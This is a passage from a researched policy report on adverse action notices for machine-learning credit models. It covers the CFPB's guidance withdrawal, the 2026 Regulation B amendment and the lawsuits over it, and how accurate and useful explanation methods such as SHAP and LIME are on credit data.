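None of these reasons is specific to adverse action notices. The CFPB said that many of its guidance documents contained interpretations inconsistent with the law, but its examples concerned other subjects, such as fees for account information. It did not say that it had misread ECOA in either circular. It described the withdrawal as "not necessarily final" and left open the possibility of reissuing some documents.

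The withdrawal ended only the agency's advice about the law. ECOA and Regulation B still require lenders to give specific and accurate principal reasons, and the Commentary still contains the passages on which the circulars relied. Refused applicants can still sue under ECOA, and state attorneys general and the bank regulators keep their powers. A court that agrees with the circulars' reasoning can reach the same result from the regulation alone.

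The National Consumer Law Center (NCLC) writes guides for lawyers who represent consumers. NCLC (2025) counted 67 withdrawn documents and explained how those lawyers could keep using them in court. A judge does not have to follow a withdrawn circular but may still find its argument persuasive.

In practice, the withdrawal weakens enforcement. The CFPB said it would not prioritize action against companies that depart from the withdrawn guidance, so a lender that checks the closest listed reason instead of the actual one is less likely to face action from its main federal rule-writer. Private lawsuits are a poor substitute for examinations, because an applicant given a false but plausible reason has no obvious cause to suspect it.

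The withdrawal also did not give lenders the certainty they had asked for. Two lawyers, Kolodziej and Chastain (2025), argued in *CFPB's Guidance Withdrawal Deepens Industry Uncertainty* that the mass withdrawal had made matters worse for the industry. Lenders did not lose an approved method for notices, because the circulars had never approved one. But the CFPB also withdrew its January 2025 policies on no-action letters and on its compliance "sandbox", later versions of two programs that the 2020 post had recommended to lenders in doubt. The post is now in the agency's online archive, where its disclaimer still refers readers to the withdrawn 2022 circular.

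### The 2026 amendment and the lawsuits

The CFPB then issued an amendment to Regulation B on April 22, 2026, that removed disparate impact but left the notice requirements unchanged. The amendment also narrowed the ban on discouraging people from applying for credit and restricted special purpose credit programs run by for-profit lenders. Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* reports that the agency adopted the rule as proposed after receiving roughly 64,500 comments, most of them opposed.

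NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B* explains that the revised Commentary treats a neutral factor as unlawful only if it works as a proxy for a protected characteristic and someone designed or applied it to help or harm people on that basis. NFHA mainly worried that a black-box model would find a proxy for race without the lender knowing. Under the new wording, that lender could argue that it had no such intent. ECOA still forbids disparate treatment, but the revised Commentary makes an accidental proxy much harder to challenge under the Act, and a lender might even benefit from not looking closely at its model.

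The National Fair Housing Alliance (NFHA) sued on May 27, 2026, according to its lawyers, Relman Colfax. Its *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026), filed in federal court in Washington, D.C., names three co-plaintiffs: Rise Economy, a California advocacy group, and BLDS and SolasAI, two firms that help lenders comply with fair lending law. The two firms have a commercial stake in the outcome, because lenders have less reason to pay for disparate impact testing if ECOA does not forbid disparate impact.

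The plaintiffs argue that the amendment conflicts with ECOA and that the CFPB skipped required steps, including convening a panel to consider the effect on small businesses. They also object to the 32-day comment period and dispute the acting director's authority to hold the post. NCLC notes that they did not ask the court for temporary relief, so the amendment took effect on July 21 while the case continued.

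The National Urban League and the Massachusetts Association of Community Development Corporations filed the October 29 suit in federal court in Massachusetts. Rouzer reported that the Legal Defense Fund and NCLC represent them. Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules* described the new case as widening an "ongoing legal battle", so NFHA's suit was evidently still undecided then.

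### Colorado's additional rights

States can go further than the federal rules. A Colorado law taking effect on January 1, 2027, gives people rights to disclosure and correction when AI is used to make decisions about them.

The right to correction is the clearer addition to the federal notice. Regulation B entitles refused applicants to the principal reasons, but it does not require the lender to correct wrong data or reconsider the application. In its 1976 report, the Senate expected that applicants who learned of a mistake could correct it. Under the regulation, they have to persuade the lender to do so. The Fair Credit Reporting Act lets people dispute errors in a credit report, but this helps less if the lender's model used information from other sources.

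The federal notice still matters for borrowers in Colorado, because their right to correct errors in their data is most useful when they know which data to check. If an applicant's notice lists "income insufficient" but the model actually lowered her score because her occupation was recorded wrongly, she would probably check the wrong record.

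## Whether explanation methods can supply accurate and useful reasons

An applicant can check the right record only if the lender has identified the right reasons for the refusal. Research on credit models suggests that the better explanation methods find factors that mattered to a refusal. But several different sets of reasons can accurately explain the same refusal, and an accurate reason is often poor advice for the applicant.

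### One refusal, several accurate answers

The reasons for a refusal can be ambiguous even with an ordinary scorecard. On the earlier invented scorecard, where the applicant scored 160 and needed 200, Regulation B's two sample methods produced different leading reasons, bank references and credit experience. Neither reason is enough to explain the refusal, because making up the shortfall on either one alone would raise the score to only 180 or 195.

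A lender with a machine-learning model has more freedom because it can choose which successful applicants to use for comparison. Sudjianto and Burakov (2026), in *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models*, measured how much that choice matters. They trained a model made of many small decision trees on simulated credit records and examined 400 refused applicants in each of five runs. They compared each applicant first with 50 people who had narrowly passed, and then with the 50 narrow passers whose records the model treated as most similar to the applicant's. Changing the comparison group changed the leading reason for 32% of applicants. Replacing the trained model with the simulation's true risk formula changed it for only about 7%.

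Sudjianto and Burakov picked one of their simulated applicants as an extreme case. She had a recent serious delinquency and was using 53% of a card limit of about $31,000. In a comparison with all applicants who narrowly passed, her delinquency accounted for more than the whole gap between her and them, and her card borrowing counted very slightly in her favor. When the comparison was limited to those who had also missed payments, who used only 27% of their limits on average, her card borrowing became the largest factor.

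In the first comparison, the age of her credit file was the second-largest factor against her, although her oldest account was more than 24 years old. The researchers had designed the simulation so that a young file carried less risk at high card use. A real model could learn an equally odd pattern, and a notice could then accurately cite "length of credit history" as a reason to someone with a 24-year history.

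### Splitting a joint effect

Factors that matter mainly in combination cause a further problem. Suppose a lender refuses anyone whose predicted risk of default is above 10%, and its model produces these predictions:

| Applicant's record | Predicted risk of default |
|---|---|
| Neither problem | 5% |
| Thin file (few accounts) only | 7% |
| High card use only | 9% |
| Both | 30% |

The lender refuses an applicant who has both problems. Shapley values, which come from game theory, divide the 25-point gap between her and someone with neither. The method adds the factors one at a time, in every possible order, and averages what each one contributes:

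- If the thin file comes first, it adds 2 points and high card use then adds 23.
- If high card use comes first, it adds 4 points and the thin file then adds 21.
- The thin file's average is (2 + 21) / 2 = 11.5 points, and the average for high card use is (23 + 4) / 2 = 13.5 points.

High card use is therefore the leading reason. But if the lender compares her with an approved applicant who has high card use but not a thin file, the gap is 21 points, and all of it is attributed to the thin file because both people have high card use. If the approved applicant has only a thin file, the gap is 23 points, and all of it is attributed to card use. Each answer is a correct Shapley calculation for the same model and person.

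The example also shows how a reason differs from recourse. Fixing either problem would lower her risk to 7% or 9% and get her approved. If her notice mentions only the thin file, she may spend years building a credit history when paying down a card would have been enough.

*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) identifies this difficulty in a procedure that researchers at Wells Fargo proposed for adverse action notices. The procedure groups related variables into factors an applicant would recognize, computes each factor's Shapley value against an approved reference profile, and reports the factors with the largest values. In the paper's example, a short credit history and high card use raise an applicant's risk score by 4, but only when they occur together. Delinquency separately adds 3 and inquiries add 2.5. The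 procedure assigns 2 each to history and card use, so a notice with two reasons would list delinquency and inquiries. Correcting the card use alone would have lowered the score by 4, more than correcting either listed factor. If the high card balance was a reporting error, the notice would give the applicant no reason to look for it.

Ranking factors by how much fixing each one would help the applicant can also fail. Some models impose a penalty if either of two factors is bad. If an applicant has both, fixing only one leaves the penalty in place, so the ranking gives neither factor any weight. Shanklin and colleagues think the law's wording and purposes favor comparing applicants with a profile close to the approval standard, but they don't think the law settles how to treat joint effects.

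They also show that three published tests of an explanation's accuracy can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. The CFPB told lenders in a 2022 circular to validate their post-hoc explanations, and NFHA demands that methods be reliable, but a lender could choose whichever test its method passes.

### How the tools perform on real credit records

FinRegLab, a nonprofit research center, ran the most detailed public test of these tools on credit data with Laura Blattner and Jann Spiess of Stanford's business school. It released the first results in April 2022 (FinRegLab, 2022), and *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness* (Blattner, Stark and colleagues, 2023) updated them. The funders included JPMorgan Chase and a Mastercard philanthropic center. The researchers tested tools from companies including SolasAI, which is now NFHA's co-plaintiff against the CFPB.

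The researchers built four models from the credit records of people who applied for credit cards in 2011 and 2012. Two were simple (a logistic regression and a small neural network), and two were complex, using 652 variables each. The researchers then took 3,000 applicants whom one of the complex models would refuse and asked for four reasons for each refusal. Five companies supplied reasons, and the researchers added four open-source tools.

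Most of the tools used SHAP or LIME. SHAP is software that approximates Shapley values, while LIME fits a simple model to the complex model's behavior around one applicant. Credit-scoring researchers study these two post-hoc methods more than any others, according to *Enhancing ML Models Interpretability for Credit Scoring* (2025).

Blattner and colleagues ran two tests of accuracy. In the first, they looked for an applicant who closely matched a refused applicant on the four stated factors. If the model approved that person, something else must have caused the refusal. In the second, they changed the refused applicant's four factors, generally for the better, and checked whether the model would approve the applicant. The table shows the averages.

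| Test | SHAP tools that ranked only harmful factors | LIME tools | Four random factors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching applicants approved, complex models (lower is better) | 4% | 28% | 33% |
| Matching applicants approved, logistic regression (lower is better) | 9% | 18% | 27% |
| Approved after the changes, complex models (higher is better) | 13% | 3% | 2% |
| Approved after the changes, logistic regression (higher is better) | 9% | 16% | 2% |

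On the complex models, the best SHAP tools did clearly better than chance, while LIME did only a little better. Two SHAP tools ranked factors by the size of their effect and ignored its direction, so they could name a factor that had helped the applicant. These tools did noticeably worse on the matching test. Two of the five companies used the weaker approaches in their commercial products, one ignoring direction and the other using LIME.

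The best SHAP tools also often disagreed with one another. On the complex models, any two of them agreed on an average of only 1.8 of the four factors. Blattner and colleagues attribute much of the disagreement to near-duplicate variables, such as 30-day and 60-day delinquencies, but grouping variables by what they describe raised agreement only to about 2.3. Grouping them by type of loan raised it to 3.1, but the four resulting categories are too broad to provide a specific reason.

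The researchers could not tell whether any tool found the true principal reasons, because nobody knew what those were. They could only compare the tools with one another, with random factors and with closely correlated ones. The data provider had also hidden the names of some variables, so the researchers could not test how lenders turn a model's factors into the wording of a notice.

A newer comparison, *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026), found that SHAP and LIME shared eight of their top ten factors on a credit dataset but agreed only weakly on the order. LIME's top factor, owning a home, ranked eleventh under SHAP. These rankings describe whole models rather than single refusals, but order matters when a notice lists only four reasons.

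### Models that need no separate explanation

A lender can avoid some of these problems by using a model that people can read directly. *Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability* (2025) describes the explainable boosting machine, developed at Microsoft Research, which learns a separate curve for each factor and adds up the results. Its explanation of a prediction is exact because it reports the same contributions it added up to make that prediction. According to the paper, the model is about as accurate as leading black-box models.

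The accuracy a lender gives up depends on which model it would otherwise use. *Interpretable hybrid credit scoring for thin-file and underbanked populations* (2026) cites a 2015 benchmark of 41 methods in which models that combine many smaller ones gained 3 to 5 points on AUC, a standard measure of how well a model ranks risky borrowers above safe ones. That gain is worthwhile for a large lender. The paper also describes hybrids designed to keep some of the gain by adding selected decision-tree effects to a logistic regression.

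A model that only adds up the separate effects of factors loses accuracy when those factors interact. In the thin-file example, such a model would add the two effects to the 5% baseline and predict 11% for an applicant with both problems, when the true figure is 30%. A developer could add a 19-point term for that combination. Anyone who inspected the model could then see the joint effect, but the lender would still have to decide how to report it in a notice.

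Interpretable models also leave open the choice of comparison group, as the scorecard example shows, but they remove doubt about what the model did. An examiner could check a notice against the model itself, which is a good argument for NFHA's 2022 principle that a model's structure should make its outcomes explainable. It doesn't follow that every post-hoc explanation of a black-box model breaks the law.

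### Whether acting on the reasons would win approval

Blattner and colleagues also asked companies to find each refused applicant a feasible way to gain approval within a year, ideally with no more than four changes. The researchers then made the suggested changes in the data and reran the models.

| Model | Average share approved | Average number of changes per applicant |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 80% | 8 |
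| Small neural network | 66% | 7 |
| Complex decision-tree model | 36% | 62 |
| Complex neural network | 27% | 137 |

On the complex decision-tree model, the most successful tool found changes that would get 98% of applicants approved, but it proposed an average of 235 changes for each. The least successful proposed only four changes and would get 7% approved. Across the four models, between a quarter and almost half of the proposed changes were larger than any the researchers saw in a year of real records.

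These figures may make recourse look harder than it is, because paying off a card improves many variables at once and the tests did not fully allow for that. But someone who pays off the card with a personal loan might gain very little.

*Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (2026) also treats the truth of a reason and its usefulness as separate questions. It tests explanations that language models write for denied requests, including applications for food assistance. An AI judge scores separately whether the stated reasons are true and whether changing those facts alone would reverse the decision. When a denial has several causes, each sufficient on its own, an explanation that names only one can be true, but the person can fix that problem and still be ineligible.

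A lender that wants to offer recourse therefore has to compute it separately. This supports the proposal by NFHA's leaders to add counterfactuals to the principal reasons rather than replace them. But Blattner and colleagues' results suggest that accurate advice for a complex model would often be too long or too demanding to follow.

### What applicants make of the reasons

There is little direct evidence on whether people understand real adverse action notices, and even less on whether they act on them. CNNMoney (2014) reported on a survey by VantageScore, a credit-scoring company, in which almost half of lenders said that unclear explanations frustrated customers, and only 10% translated them into Spanish. Because the survey asked lenders, it doesn't show what applicants understood. PYMNTS's *63% of Cardholders Don’t Understand Credit Limit Decisions* covers a survey of 2,199 cardholders,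 but the survey asked about credit limits in general, not notices.

The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates financial firms in Britain, ran the closest thing to a proper test, an online experiment for its *Credit where credit is due* (2025). *Annex. Credit where credit is due* (2025) describes a design with 8,860 participants in four groups. Each participant judged whether five credit card decisions were right. Two were right, and the other three each contained a mistake: wrong data, too much weight on one factor, or a relevant factor left out.

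One group saw the applicant's details beside the averages for past applicants. Another saw the factors the algorithm had used, with the importance and direction of each. A third saw a combination of the two, and a fourth also saw the decision rule. When one applicant was correctly refused, the factor-based explanation gave four debt collections in the past two years as the only reason.

According to the FCA's summary, the type of explanation significantly affected how well people judged the decisions, but the effect depended on the kind of error. The law firm Lewis Silkin (2025) noted that participants welcomed extra information and felt more confident about disagreeing with a decision. Their confidence doesn't mean they were right, and because the cases were invented, the experiment can't show whether a refused applicant would correct an error or later get a loan. NFHA's belief that clearer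 notices would help applicants is plausible but mostly untested.

### What one notice cannot show about discrimination

Suppose a lender refuses 300 of 1,000 applicants from one racial group and 150 of 1,000 from another, all for high credit card use. All 450 notices may be accurate, but none of them shows that the lender refused one group twice as often as the other. An applicant would need the decisions on everyone else to see the gap, and more evidence to judge whether it was justified, including whether card use predicts default equally well in both groups.

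Shanklin and colleagues argue that accurate notices discourage discrimination mainly in cases of disparate treatment. Even then, an applicant may need to compare her application with similar ones to recognize a false reason.

Outsiders have trouble making that comparison across a lender's whole business. Researchers can compare approval rates for applicants with similar observable risk, but *Algorithmic Bias in Lending* (2025) points out that online lenders' models often use thousands of proprietary variables. A gap that looks like discrimination may come from a variable the researchers cannot see. The lender and its examiners are much better able to test for it.

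Black, Bogen and colleagues (2026) report in *The Fair Lending Model* that many lenders already do such testing. They interviewed 35 engineers, lawyers, vendors and regulators. Every interviewee at an institution covered by fair lending law described a dedicated fair lending team, and almost all said they were expected to test models for discrimination. Staff review a model's variables for protected characteristics and close stand-ins, and some lenders sort variables into green, yellow and red lists. The highest-risk models, such as those used for underwriting, also go through a disparate impact review.

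The details varied widely between lenders, particularly how they searched for less discriminatory alternatives. The researchers approached more than 100 people, partly through their own contacts, so those who agreed to talk may come from the more careful institutions. They found that lenders did this testing mainly because regulators examined them, so the CFPB's retreat from enforcement threatens the testing more than the notices, which the regulation still requires. The interviews took place before the CFPB removed disparate impact from Regulation B, although Black and colleagues note that courts have consistently read ECOA itself as forbidding it.

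NFHA calls for population-level interpretability and testing, which can address disparities between groups that individual notices leave out. Testing reveals these disparities, and interpretability can help show which variables produce them. Blattner and colleagues found that some tools could identify variables behind a large share of a model's racial disparities. But dropping a few of those variables barely improved fairness and made the models much less accurate. Automated searches, which built fairness into model training, produced better alternatives. In *Operationalizing the Search for Less Discriminatory Alternatives in Fair Lending*, Gillis, Meursault and Ustun (2024) also developed a search method and found on real consumer finance data that models can discriminate unnecessarily without anyone intending it.

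These results support the objection that a lender can find a fairer model without fully understanding its current one. But the lender still needs interpretability to judge the variables in the model it uses, even if a search finds nothing better.
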